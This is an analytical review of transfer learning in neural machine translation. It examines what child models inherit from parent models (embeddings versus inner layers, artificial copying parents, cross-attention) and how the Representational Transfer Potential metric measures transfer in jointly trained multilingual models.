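The researchers recommend choosing auxiliary languages for lexical overlap rather than similar grammar. The experiments support this as practical advice, but they do not fully separate the effects of the two. Spanish and Portuguese share both words and grammar, and no experiment tested languages with many shared words but different grammar. Similar grammar might make shared words more useful even if it does little by itself.

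The result also does not settle the dispute about parents. A parent trained on one language pair may be the child's only source of knowledge about a similar grammar, whereas NLLB-200 has already learned from about 200 languages, so another language with the same grammar may add little. The auxiliary datasets were also as small as the child's, and the model trained on them alongside the child's language rather than beforehand. The experiments therefore could not test whether a large parent corpus makes up for a lack of overlap.

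Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model is closer to current practice. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) recommends the NLLB models as the default for low-resource translation, which leaves little reason to train a new parent for each child. Developers may still have to choose which of the model's languages to use as the starting point for a new language. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) fine-tunes NLLB-200 for two Indigenous languages, Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu, using the tokeniser setting for Paraguayan Guarani, which the model already covered.

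## What a child model inherits from its parent

Even parents trained on shuffled sentences help a child. To find out what a child gets from its parent, Aji, Bogoychev and colleagues (2020), in *In Neural Machine Translation, What Does Transfer Learning Transfer?*, transferred only some parts of a parent. They also built artificial parents that had learned only to copy or replace tokens. The layers between the embeddings mattered far more than the embeddings, and even a parent trained on random strings gave a small gain. Aji and colleagues concluded that there is less "transfer" in transfer learning than researchers had thought. Later experiments only partly support this conclusion.

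### Embeddings and inner layers

The four parents translated from German to English, English to German, Russian to English and English to Russian. The children translated into English from Burmese (18,000 sentence pairs), Indonesian (88,000) and Turkish (415,000). The choice of parent made little difference. The Burmese child, for example, scored between 17.1 and 17.8 BLEU with all four.

Aji and colleagues then divided the parameters into the embeddings and everything else, which they called the inner layers. Their embeddings were tied, so each token had a single vector, used to represent it in the source and in the translation so far and to score it as the next token. The table shows results with the German-to-English parent.

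| Transferred from the parent | Burmese | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 20.6 | 19.0 |
| Embeddings only | 3.0 | 18.2 | 19.1 |
| Inner layers only | 13.6 | 25.3 | 19.4 |
| Both | 17.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 |

Another table in the paper lists the last row's scores under the English-to-Russian parent and gives 17.3, 26.3 and 20.1 for the German-to-English parent. Despite this mix-up, the pattern is still that inner layers help on their own, while embeddings help only if the inner layers are transferred too.

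Aji and colleagues checked whether the embeddings failed when transferred alone because German–English vectors fit Burmese poorly. They took a fully trained child, reset one part to random values and trained it again on the same data. When they reset the inner layers, the Burmese score fell to 3.6, although the embeddings now came from a good Burmese model. A poor fit therefore cannot be the main reason. Trained embeddings seem to be of little use to layers that have not learned to process them.

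Resetting the embeddings gave 13.3 BLEU for Burmese, about the same as transferring only the inner layers from the parent. The inner layers had already adapted to Burmese by then, but this did not help the child relearn its embeddings from 18,000 sentences. For Turkish, which had over 20 times as much data, the same reset lowered the score by only 0.3 BLEU.

### Which vector goes to which token

Parent and child have different vocabularies, so someone has to decide which parent vector each child token receives. Aji and colleagues compared four methods:

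- Random assignment gives each child token an arbitrary parent vector, as Zoph and colleagues did.
- Frequency assignment gives the child's most common token the vector of the parent's most common token, and so on down the list.
- Token matching copies a vector if the same token occurs in both vocabularies, and starts all other tokens with random vectors.
- A joint vocabulary, which Nguyen and Chiang had used, covers both language pairs from the start, so every token keeps its vector. Its drawback is that developers have to know the child's language before they train the parent.

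| Embeddings | Burmese, German-to-English parent | Indonesian | Turkish | Burmese, English-to-German parent | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not transferred | 13.6 | 25.3 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 24.9 | 19.3 |
| Random | 13.9 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 13.8 | 23.9 | 19.3 |
| By frequency | 14.2 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 24.3 | 19.4 |
| Token matching | 17.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 27.5 | 20.2 |
| Joint vocabulary | 18.5 | 27.5 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 28.0 | 19.6 |

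Randomly assigning the parent's word vectors to the child's words worked about as well as starting from new random vectors, or worse, except for Burmese with the English-to-German parent. If the Indonesian word for "fish" starts with the German vector for "parliament", the inner layers process it as "parliament" until training has moved the vector. Training has to correct thousands of such errors using very little text. Zoph and colleagues relied on training to sort out the scrambled vectors, but Aji and colleagues conclude that it cannot do so.

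But their test was probably harsher than the original, because Zoph's team scrambled only the source embeddings, whereas shuffling a vocabulary with tied embeddings also scrambles the English vectors. The large gain from token matching for Burmese may likewise come mostly from the target side. Burmese has its own script, so most of the tokens that a Burmese–English model can share with a German–English one are English words, numbers and punctuation on that side.

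Token matching became a standard method. *ConsistTL* (2022), for example, uses it as a baseline and adds a way for the child to learn from the parent's predictions as well as its parameters.

### Mapping the child's words into the parent's space

Token matching does nothing for words that are spelled differently in the two languages. Kim, Gao and Ney (2019), in *Effective Cross-lingual Transfer of Neural Machine Translation Models without Shared Vocabularies*, had already proposed a remedy. They train embeddings for the child's language on ordinary text without translations, then look for a matrix $W$ that moves these vectors close to the parent's source embeddings:

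$$\min_W\sum_{(f,f')\in S}\lVert W E_{\text{child}}(f)-E_{\text{parent}}(f')\rVert$$

The list $S$ pairs child words $f$ with parent words $f'$ and does not require a dictionary. In the main experiments, an algorithm first looked for a matrix that makes the two sets of vectors hard to tell apart, then refined it using pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours. The mapped vectors replace the parent's source embeddings before normal training on the child's corpus.

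Suppose Basque "ur" (water) is at (2, 0) and "su" (fire) at (0, 1), while the German parent has "Wasser" at (0, 2) and "Feuer" at (−1, 0). A counterclockwise quarter-turn moves both Basque words onto their German translations. It also moves "etxe" (house) from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which is correct if "Haus" is there. So the method depends on words having a similar arrangement in both languages.

Kim and colleagues trained a German-to-English parent on 10 million sentence pairs and each child on between 4,500 and 17,000 pairs. All scores are for translation into English. Each of the last three rows adds one technique to the row above.

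| System | Basque | Slovenian | Belarusian | Azerbaijani | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parent | 1.7 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Joint training with German | 5.1 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 8.7 |
| Plain transfer | 4.9 | 19.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| Mapped embeddings | 7.4 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Noise in the parent's source text | 8.2 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 10.1 |
| Synthetic training pairs | 9.7 | 22.1 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

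Mapping added 1.4 to 3.3 BLEU. Inserting, deleting and moving German words as noise was meant to make the encoder depend less on German word order. This noise lowered the parent's score by 1.0 but raised every child's. The synthetic pairs came from the parent's corpus, with a placeholder replacing every German token missing from the child's vocabulary.

Only part of the gain from mapped embeddings comes from their match with the parent. In Kim and colleagues' Azerbaijani experiments, unmapped embeddings raised the score from 5.3 to 6.3, probably because these vectors had been trained on extra Azerbaijani text. Mapping them to German embeddings raised the score to 7.4, but mapping them to English embeddings gave 7.1, even though the parent's encoder had never received English input. A close fit with the encoder may therefore account for only a small part of the benefit.

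The method solves a different problem from token matching. Kim's models had separate source and target embeddings, so the English side transferred intact and the gains concern only the new source language. Developers face the same problem when they extend a language model to a new language. *Dictionaries to the Rescue* (Sakajo, Ide and colleagues, 2025) estimates the new embeddings from bilingual dictionaries, which exist for many languages that have little text.

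### Parents that learned only to copy

When Aji and colleagues gave a parent model Indonesian sentences before any training on Indonesian, it copied most of the words. In "Bank Mandiri bisa masuk dari mikro hingga korporasi .", it changed only the fourth and sixth words. On average, the untrained child models copied 75% of their input, largely in the original order. Translation models have to copy names and numbers, and they seem to do the same with unfamiliar tokens. Training removes most of this copying, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a German translation model built on mBART still copied slightly more than one trained from scratch (10.8% of its output compared with 9.3%).

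If copying in order is useful to a child, a parent that can only copy should help too. Aji and colleagues trained such parents on English sentences, on Chinese sentences and on random strings, in which no token helps predict the next. For each kind of text, they also trained a substitution parent, replacing every source token with another according to a fixed one-to-one list. This parent has to learn which source token corresponds to which target token, as a translation model does. The last column shows the Turkish child's score on the development set after 10,000 training steps.

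| Parent | Burmese | Indonesian | Turkish | Turkish, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 20.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| Random strings, copying | 6.2 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| Random strings, substitution | 7.9 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.1 |
| Chinese, copying | 8.3 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Chinese, substitution | 11.2 | 23.5 | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| English, copying | 10.4 | 23.3 | 18.5 | 16.0 |
| English, substitution | 12.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
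| German to English | 17.8 | 27.4 | 20.3 | 20.2 |

Every artificial parent helped the Burmese and Indonesian child models. The Turkish child model learned faster at first with a parent, but it ended up no better than without one, except for a gain of 0.3 BLEU in one case.

Children translated better when their parents had trained on real text rather than random strings, which suggests that a parent passes on some statistical regularities of language. English parents worked better than Chinese ones, and Aji and colleagues attribute this to the English embeddings that the children could reuse. But the English parents had also been trained to output English, the children's target language, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Parents trained on substitution nearly always worked at least as well as those trained on copying. Aji and colleagues suspect that a model with tied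 embeddings can learn to copy in ways that make it a poor starting point for translation.

### Shares of the Burmese gain

The German-to-English parent raised the Burmese score by 13.8 BLEU, from 4.0 to 17.8. It is tempting to divide this gain among its possible sources:

| Transferred | Gain in BLEU | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Inner layers of the German-to-English parent | 9.6 | 70% |
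| English copying parent | 6.4 | 46% |
| Random substitution parent | 3.9 | 28% |
| Random copying parent | 2.2 | 16% |

These shares add up to 160% because the experiments do not remove separate pieces of the same parent, so the shares overlap. The inner layers of a German-to-English model can also copy, so the 70% probably includes much of what a copying parent would provide. The English copying parent has also learned whatever the random one has. Aji and colleagues say their method can show that something is sufficient for part of the gain, but not that it is the only source.

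The parts also depend on each other. Embeddings alone lowered the Burmese score by 1.0, but adding them to the inner layers raised it by 4.2. The part of the gain that appears only when both are present is

$$(17.8-4.0)-(13.6-4.0)-(3.0-4.0)=5.2$$

Some of the gain can't be credited to either part alone, and any rule for dividing it is arbitrary. The artificial parents have the same problem, because the gain from replacing random strings with Chinese text depends on the parent's task. It is 2.1 BLEU for copying parents and 3.3 for substitution parents.

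The inner layers' share depends on the set-up. With the English-to-German parent, the inner layers alone gave the Burmese child 6.8 of 13.5 BLEU, or 50%. This parent's decoder had learned to produce German, which may explain why the child depended more on the English embeddings.

### A substitute for warm-up

Transformer training usually starts with a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of each training step) rises gradually from near zero. Aji and colleagues tested whether starting from a parent model could replace the warm-up. Their child model translated English to German and had plenty of training data, so faster training mattered more than making up for a lack of data.

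| Starting point | Final BLEU | Steps to reach 34 BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.6 | 48,000 |
| Random, no warm-up | 0.0 | – |
| English substitution parent | 35.4 | 60,000 |
| English-to-Russian parent, inner layers only | 35.7 | 40,000 |
| English-to-Russian parent, token matching | 35.7 | 34,000 |
| English-to-Russian parent, token matching, no warm-up | 35.6 | 22,000 |

The Russian parent did not improve the child's final score, but it made warm-up unnecessary and more than halved the training steps, not counting the parent's. With enough text, the child could apparently learn on its own anything useful it would have inherited. This result covers only one language pair, however, and Kocmi found that some high-resource children do end up better with a parent.

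A model can train without learning-rate warm-up even if it starts with no knowledge of language. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) traces the need for warm-up to large gradients near the output at the start of training, which make large steps unstable. Changing where normalisation happens within each layer solves the problem. *GradInit* (2021) instead adjusts the scale of the random starting weights without changing the architecture. A German-to-English model initialised this way scored 36.1 BLEU without warm-up, compared with 35.6 for standard training with warm-up.

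The increase in speed is better evidence that the parent passes on something about language or translation. Even with warm-up, the child of the Russian parent needed up to 14,000 fewer steps, while the child of the English substitution parent needed 12,000 more.

### Better initialisation or knowledge of language

Aji and colleagues recommend looking for better ways to initialise models, since this might bring the benefits of transfer without a parent. The random-string results partly support this idea. For Burmese, a parent trained on random strings instead of language provided 28% of the gain. But this parent had learned to link source and target positions and to replace one token with another, so well-scaled weights don't explain all of that 28%.

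Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on language models in *Procedural Pretraining*. They first trained small transformers on artificial tasks such as balancing brackets, then on tasks such as sorting and addition. When they shuffled the weights within each layer after the first stage, which preserves the weights' sizes but destroys their arrangement, accuracy dropped sharply. The benefit therefore came from what the weights had learned to compute. None of the translation studies described here shuffled a parent's weights, so it is unknown how much of the Burmese gain comes from the sizes of the weights alone.

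A parent can also learn something useful about translation without any human language. *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation* (He, Blackwood and colleagues, 2022) used the same Burmese corpus to test more elaborate artificial parents. One parent learned from strings of random tokens, which a program replaced one for one and reordered. The program split each string in two, kept splitting the halves, and sometimes swapped two neighbouring parts, so that whole blocks moved together as phrases do in translation. Another parent learned from phrase pairs cut from the child's own corpus and joined at random. A third learned from German–English text with words replaced by nonsense tokens. Scores are in spBLEU, for translation into English.

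| Parent | Burmese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 18.2 |
| Random strings, copying | 3.2 | 16.8 |
| Random strings, one-to-one replacement | 6.7 | 21.8 |
| Random strings, replacement and reordering | 11.4 | 23.1 |
| The child's own phrases, recombined | 14.0 | 27.3 |
| German–English with nonsense tokens | 16.4 | 29.0 |

A parent trained to reorder blocks of meaningless tokens improved the Burmese child by 7.3 points, 59% of the gain from the disguised German–English text. The 28% estimate was therefore low, and the share of the gain that needs no language depends on how good an artificial parent researchers can design. Recombining phrases from the child's own data helped even more, without text from any other language, so fuller use of that data can provide much of what a parent normally does. For Turkish, however, none of the parents trained on random strings helped.

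The two studies' results on copying conflict. Random copying raised the Burmese score by 2.2 in Aji's experiment and lowered it by 0.9 in this one. Zoph's team had also found an English copying parent harmful, which Aji and colleagues attribute to that model's separate source and target embeddings. The value of a copying parent evidently depends on details of the set-up.

This evidence supports the view that a child inherits less knowledge of particular languages than its BLEU gain suggests. The rest of the gain does not necessarily come only from a better starting point for training, because a child can also inherit skills that translation requires, such as aligning positions and moving phrases. In both studies, parents trained on real or disguised translations were also better than parents trained on random strings.

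### Inside the inner layers

Aji and colleagues measured only translation quality, which cannot show where in the inner layers the useful part is stored. For example, if the encoder and the cross-attention hold the same information, resetting only one of them may barely reduce translation quality.

Studies that train language models on artificial data have tried to identify which layers carry the useful part of what is inherited, with conflicting results. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on patterns that simple rules produce on a grid, then on English web text. Resetting the attention layers between the two stages hurt results the most, while keeping the feed-forward layers gave worse results than resetting them. Jiang and colleagues, who used other artificial tasks, found that the feed-forward layers were more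 useful to keep for English text.

Which parts of the parent the child should inherit may depend on both models' tasks. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model trained first on copying and then on a recall task reached 18.8% accuracy on recall when it kept all its layers from the first stage, and 99.0% when it kept only the attention. Aji's copying parents might also have helped more if the children had inherited only part of the parents' inner layers.

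In *Cross-Attention is All You Need*, Gheini, Ren and May (2021) froze different parts of a French-to-English parent model. Each child model replaced either the source or the target language, was trained on 159,000 to 612,000 sentence pairs, and started with random embeddings for its new language.

| What the child trained | Romanian–English | Japanese–English | German–English | Hausa–English | French–Spanish | French–German |
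|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, no parent | 29.0 | 9.2 | 30.8 | 5.4 | 24.4 | 18.5 |
| New embeddings only | 29.8 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 8.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| New embeddings and cross-attention | 30.9 | 9.8 | 35.0 | 8.4 | 26.5 | 19.6 |
| The same, cross-attention reset | 27.9 | 8.4 | 33.3 | 7.0 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| New embeddings and all inner layers | 31.0 | 11.8 | 36.2 | 8.8 | 27.3 | 21.4 |

The second row is hard to explain as better initialisation. With new source embeddings, unchanged inner layers trained on French handled German, Romanian and Hausa better than a whole model trained from scratch on the child's data. Random layers cannot do this. A Turkish–English model in *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) scored 4.4 BLEU when only its embeddings were trained and its random inner layers stayed frozen, compared with 24.3 when everything was trained. The French layers must therefore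 perform computations that are useful for other source languages. Adding a new target language this way was harder, with French–German scoring 11.6.

Resetting the cross-attention lowered every child's score, so the parent's cross-attention contained something useful. The experiment does not show how much of that benefit is specific to French, because nobody froze an artificial parent in the same way.

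Gheini and colleagues also looked up the nearest French embedding for each of about 2,000 German embeddings. When only the child's embeddings and cross-attention were trained, the nearest French word was a correct translation 55% of the time. Ordinary training with the other layers frozen had thus produced much the same match that Kim and colleagues compute in advance. The German embeddings also worked when inserted into the French-to-Spanish child, which had never been trained on German. The resulting model scored 9.2 BLEU on German-to-Spanish translation, compared with 7.2 and 12.0 for models trained on 50,000 and 100,000 German–Spanish sentence pairs.

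When all the child's inner layers were trained too, it translated better, but only 19.7% of the nearest French words were correct. A child can therefore benefit from its parent without ending up with the same representations, so a gain in BLEU is not by itself evidence that the two languages share a space in the finished model.

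## Measuring transfer inside a jointly trained model

Joint training can improve translation for a low-resource language without any transfer from the other source languages. When a model translates many languages into English, its decoder trains on the English side of every corpus and may just get better at producing English. Johnson and colleagues suggested in 2016 that this, along with the similarity of their source languages, might explain why their joint models did better.

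Stap, Niculae and Monz (2023), in *Viewing Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Machine Translation Through a Representational Lens*, looked for signs of real transfer in cross-attention. Languages tended to gain more if their context vectors resembled those of languages with better translations. Two controlled experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence of transfer than this correlation, which does not show that similarity caused the gains.

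### More English for the decoder

Joint training helps mainly with translation into English. *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation* (Fan, Bhosale and colleagues, 2020), which introduced M2M, compared bilingual models with a joint model trained on language pairs that include English. The joint model scored higher into English (31.0 BLEU against 27.9) but slightly lower out of English (24.2 against 24.5). Extra English text would explain this, because the decoder trains on it only when English is the output.

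The researchers tested the explanation on 11 Slavic languages using back-translation. They used a model to translate English sentences into each language, then paired each synthetic translation, as the source, with its original English sentence. This let them train each bilingual model on the same English text as the joint model. The bilingual models averaged 23.1 BLEU without the extra text and 25.2 with it, while the joint model averaged 25.1, so the additional English could account for the joint model's whole average gain.

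The test is flawed because a multilingual model apparently produced the back-translations, so what it had learned from other languages could reach the bilingual models through them. An average of 23.1 also suggests that most of the languages already had plenty of data. For Belarusian, which had little, M2M scored 12.7 and a bilingual model scored 3.2. Fan and colleagues attribute that gain to transfer from Russian.

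Meng and Monz (2024), in *Disentangling the Roles of Target-Side Transfer and Regularization in Multilingual Machine Translation*, studied translation out of English, where they could keep the amount of added English constant and change the other language. They started with 100,000 English–German sentence pairs, which gave 7.4 BLEU, and added pairs from one other corpus:

| Pairs added | English–Dutch | English–Chinese | More English–German |
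|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| 100,000 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 19.9 |

With a million added pairs, Dutch helped more than Chinese, so the amount of English cannot be the only cause. But Chinese helped too, and when less data was added it helped at least as much as Dutch. Meng and Monz attribute this to regularisation, in which a second task keeps the model from fitting the peculiarities of a small corpus. Any improvement credited to transfer could therefore also come from the additional English or from regularisation.

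Ordinary regularisation may not fully substitute for more languages. In his thesis, defended in November 2025, Stap fine-tuned the language model Tower on 30 translation directions and raised weight decay, a standard regulariser, tenfold. Scores for translation between languages missing from the fine-tuning data did not improve (0.483 compared with 0.490 on a variant of COMET).

### Gains and losses in 52 languages

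Stap and colleagues trained a 93-million-parameter transformer on TED talks to translate between English and 58 other languages, for a total of 116 directions. They did not oversample small corpora. For comparison, they trained bilingual models and a joint model that translated only into English. The table gives average BLEU into English on 2,009 Wikipedia sentences, which were available in 52 of the source languages.

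| Training pairs | Languages | Bilingual | Joint, into English only | Joint, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 12 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 to 150,000 | 23 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Over 150,000 | 17 | 18.6 | 15.0 | 17.9 |

Joint training in both directions raised scores by 8.5 BLEU for low-resource languages and 4.5 for mid-resource ones, but lowered scores for high-resource languages by 0.7. *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild* (2019) had reported the same trade-off and found it stronger when translating into English than out of English.

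These averages fit the rival explanation as well as they fit transfer, because a language with 5,000 sentence pairs gets much more new English from joint training than one with 200,000 pairs from the same collection of talks. The joint model trained in both directions did better than the one trained only into English, although both had the same English text. This is stronger evidence of transfer, but the advantage could also come from regularisation.

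The strongest objection to the English explanation is that gains differ so much between individual languages. Bosnian gained 20.1 BLEU and Tamil only 3.6, although they share a decoder and have corpora of similar size (146,000 and 156,000 English tokens, according to Stap's thesis). The data includes two very close relatives of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, but no other language from Tamil's family is among the 51 that the thesis lists.

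### Similarity at the cross-attention

To compare two source languages, Stap and colleagues gave the model the same sentence in each and made the decoder follow the same English reference $y$. At every step $t$, they recorded the context vector $c_t$ in the last decoder layer. The similarity of languages $\ell$ and $\ell'$ is the average cosine over the $T$ steps of each sentence and over all sentences in the test set $D$:

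$$\text{xsim}(\ell,\ell')=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\big(c_t(x^{\ell},y),\,c_t(x^{\ell'},y)\big)$$

Kudugunta and colleagues compared averaged token vectors, and fixing the English text avoids a weakness of that method. Just before the decoder writes "car", its context vector should reflect "voiture" for the French sentence and "Auto" for the German one, wherever those words appear in their sentences.

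French and Portuguese had a similarity of 0.86, and Greek and French 0.78. Belarusian scored 0.75 with Ukrainian and 0.59 with Bengali. The full set of scores in Stap's thesis shows high similarity among the Romance languages and among the Slavic languages. High-resource languages also tended to resemble each other, and so did some low-resource languages with close high-resource relatives, such as Galician.

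As with Kudugunta's SVCCA scores, the ranking of language pairs is more reliable than the absolute values. The researchers give no score for unrelated sentences and do not correct for anisotropy. The identical English text also makes the decoder's queries more alike, which could raise every score.

### Representational Transfer Potential

Stap and colleagues combined these similarities with the quality of the bilingual models in a score called Representational Transfer Potential (RTP). If $B_\ell$ is the BLEU score of the bilingual model for language $\ell$, and $N$ the number of other source languages, then

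$$\text{RTP}(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell'\neq\ell}\frac{B_{\ell'}-B_{\ell}}{\max|\Delta B|}\;\text{xsim}(\ell,\ell')$$

The denominator is the largest difference in BLEU. The published formula lacks the factor $1/N$, but the reported values are too small for a plain sum. Similar languages raise a language's score if their translations are better and lower it if they are worse.

Suppose bilingual models score 2 BLEU on each of languages A and B, and 22 on language C. A's similarity to C is 0.8, and B's is 0.6. The similarity between A and B does not matter because their BLEU scores are equal.

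$$\text{RTP}(A)=\tfrac12(0+0.8)=0.4,\quad \text{RTP}(B)=\tfrac12(0+0.6)=0.3,\quad \text{RTP}(C)=\tfrac12(-0.8-0.6)=-0.7$$

RTP thus predicts that A will gain most from joint training, that B will gain somewhat less, and that C will lose.

Across the 52 languages, RTP had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the change in BLEU from bilingual to joint training, and 0.73 on a second test set, NTREX-128. Both tests used the same models, so the second shows that the correlation does not depend on the test sentences, but it is not an independent test of the explanation.

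Bosnian, which gained the most of any language, had an RTP of 0.28, while Hebrew had an RTP of −0.39 and lost 3.7 BLEU. Galician and Finnish fit this pattern less well. Their RTPs were almost the same (0.23 and 0.21), but Galician gained 16.8 BLEU and Finnish 3.8. The researchers acknowledge that RTP explains only part of the gains.

### Weak languages have more to gain

In the example, if all the similarities were 0.7, C would still have an RTP of −0.7, and A and B would both have 0.35. Much of the score therefore reflects how weak a language's bilingual model is, and languages with weak models also have the most room to improve. RTP and the BLEU gain are also linked arithmetically, because the bilingual score enters both with a minus sign. They would correlate even if a language's joint score were unrelated to its bilingual score.

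The paper partly answers this objection by removing one component of RTP at a time. Without similarity, RTP just ranks languages from the weakest bilingual model to the strongest, and this ranking correlated with the gains at 0.56. Average similarity without the BLEU differences correlated at 0.28 (the paper's text mistakenly gives 0.77, which the thesis corrects). The weakness of the bilingual models alone thus accounts for about 31% of the variation in the ranks, and full RTP for 59%.

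Similarity therefore seems to add information, though 52 languages are too few for precise estimates. The approximate 95% intervals are 0.34 to 0.72 for weakness alone and 0.63 to 0.86 for RTP, and they would probably be wider if they accounted for the fact that related languages are not independent cases.

Stap and colleagues also report that linguistic distances, such as distance in the family tree, hardly correlate with the gains (−0.14 to 0.14). This comparison favours RTP, because RTP includes BLEU differences, which account for much of its correlation with the gains, while the distances were tested without them. A fairer comparison would replace similarity with family distance in the RTP formula.

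The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the similarities come from the finished joint model. If that model represents Tamil poorly for any reason, Tamil will have both unusual context vectors and bad translations. The researchers conclude from the correlation that the gains come "not as a side effect of increased target data size". This conclusion is too strong, because they did not train bilingual models on the extra English, which Fan and colleagues had done.

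### The same amount of data from different partners

A smaller experiment does control the amount of English. For Belarusian and Bengali, each with roughly 4,000 sentence pairs, Stap and colleagues picked the five partner languages that contributed most to RTP and the five that contributed least. They reduced the corpora so that both groups had the same amount of data, then trained a joint model with each group. The paper and the thesis describe this reduction differently, but the groups are equal in size in both accounts.

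| Partners | Belarusian, Wikipedia | Belarusian, TED | Bengali, Wikipedia | Bengali, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Bottom five | 2.3 | 9.4 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Top five | 5.4 | 16.2 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| All languages | 7.0 | 24.9 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

The top partners were better by 2.5 to 6.8 BLEU, a difference that the amount of English cannot explain. The bottom partners provided about a third of the top partners' gain in three of the four tests and none of it in the fourth. Because even distant languages may transfer something, this third is a rough upper limit on what the additional English and regularisation contributed here. The share could differ with the much larger full corpus.

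The experiment seems to test similarity rather than RTP. Bengali's top partners include Marathi, which has only 9,300 sentence pairs and so probably a weak bilingual model, while its bottom partners include Spanish, which has 195,000. Both lists follow the order of the similarity scores. Belarusian's top partners are all Slavic languages in Cyrillic script, so anyone choosing by relatedness might have picked them too. Bengali's top partners are less obvious, since they include Mongolian and Armenian.

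### Sentences available in several languages

To find out what makes context vectors similar, Stap and colleagues trained regression models to predict this similarity for all 1,326 pairs of source languages from properties of the data and the languages. They tested each model on a language left out of its training. The table gives the average error of the most accurate type of model, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

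| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random input | 0.061 |
| Shared subwords | 0.031 |
| Multi-parallel overlap | 0.034 |
| Share of the vocabulary in use | 0.035 |
| Corpus size | 0.046 |
| Family distance | 0.049 |
| Syntactic distance | 0.050 |
| All linguistic distances | 0.034 |
| All data properties | 0.021 |
| Everything | 0.016 |

Multi-parallel overlap measures how many English sentences have translations in both languages. If $S_\ell$ is the set of English sentences in the corpus of language $\ell$, the overlap is

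$$\frac{|S_\ell\cap S_{\ell'}|}{|S_\ell\cup S_{\ell'}|}$$

Multi-parallel overlap is the fraction of the distinct sentences in two corpora that appear in both. For corpora of 100 and 60 sentences with 40 in common, it is 40/120, or a third. Stap and colleagues call it the most important property because shuffling its values worsened the predictions of all three types of regression model more than shuffling any other property did. However, shared subwords predicted better when each property was used alone.

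Shared English sentences could plausibly align two languages, because the decoder has to produce the same words from both. But the overlap measure also reflects corpus size. A corpus of 4,500 sentences contained entirely in one of 200,000 has an overlap of just over 2%, whereas two large corpora of TED talks will share much of their text. High overlap is therefore impossible for the pairs in which a low-resource language could benefit most from a high-resource one. Galician still resembles some high-resource languages, so that similarity must have another source.

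Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how much aligned text helps. *From Unaligned to Aligned* (2025) continued training two models on five million tokens, either from TED talks available in many languages or from unrelated multilingual text. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy in high-resource languages was 41.4% with the TED talks, 36.3% with the unrelated text and 33.7% without further training. The two kinds of text came from different sources, so differences in quality or subject matter might explain the gap.

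Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, instead varied the share of translated sentences in a model's training text. Alignment between languages reached similar levels without any translations. Adding translations at most sped up alignment early in training and reduced the number of language-specific neurons. In Stap's thesis, fine-tuning Tower on more translation directions helped even when no sentence appeared in more than one language pair. Multi-parallel text may therefore strengthen alignment, but it is not necessary for it.

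### Pulling the context vectors together

The nearest thing to a causal test is a training loss that makes context vectors more similar. Stap and colleagues alternated ordinary batches with batches of triples, each containing an English sentence $y$ and its translations $x^1$ and $x^2$ in two other languages. For a triple, the model minimised

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x^1,y)+\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x^2,y)+\lambda\sum_t\Big(1-\cos\big(c_t(x^1,y)-\bar c,\;c_t(x^2,y)-\bar c\big)\Big)$$

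The first two terms are the usual translation losses, and the third falls as the two languages' context vectors become more alike. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. They subtracted the mean context vector $\bar c$ so that a few dominant dimensions would not determine the cosine. They did not do this for their similarity scores. As a control, they trained a model on the same triples without the third term.

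| Joint model, both directions | Low, Wikipedia | Mid, Wikipedia | High, Wikipedia | Low, TED | Mid, TED | High, TED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.7 | 16.8 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 31.2 |
| With triples | 9.9 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 30.1 | 31.0 |
| With triples and similarity loss | 11.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 21.8 | 30.7 | 30.4 |

With the extra term, translation improved significantly for all 12 low-resource languages on both test sets. The control model was trained on the same English text but did no better than an ordinarily trained model, so the improvement came from the extra term rather than from additional decoder training.

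The improvement of 1.6 BLEU over the control on Wikipedia text is small next to the 8.5 BLEU that low-resource languages gained from joint training. The experiment shows that extra similarity can help, but not that similarity caused the original gain. The researchers did not report how far each language's vectors moved, so we cannot check whether the languages that moved most also gained most. They also did not try a loss that pulls unrelated sentences together, which would show whether part of the benefit comes from regularisation.

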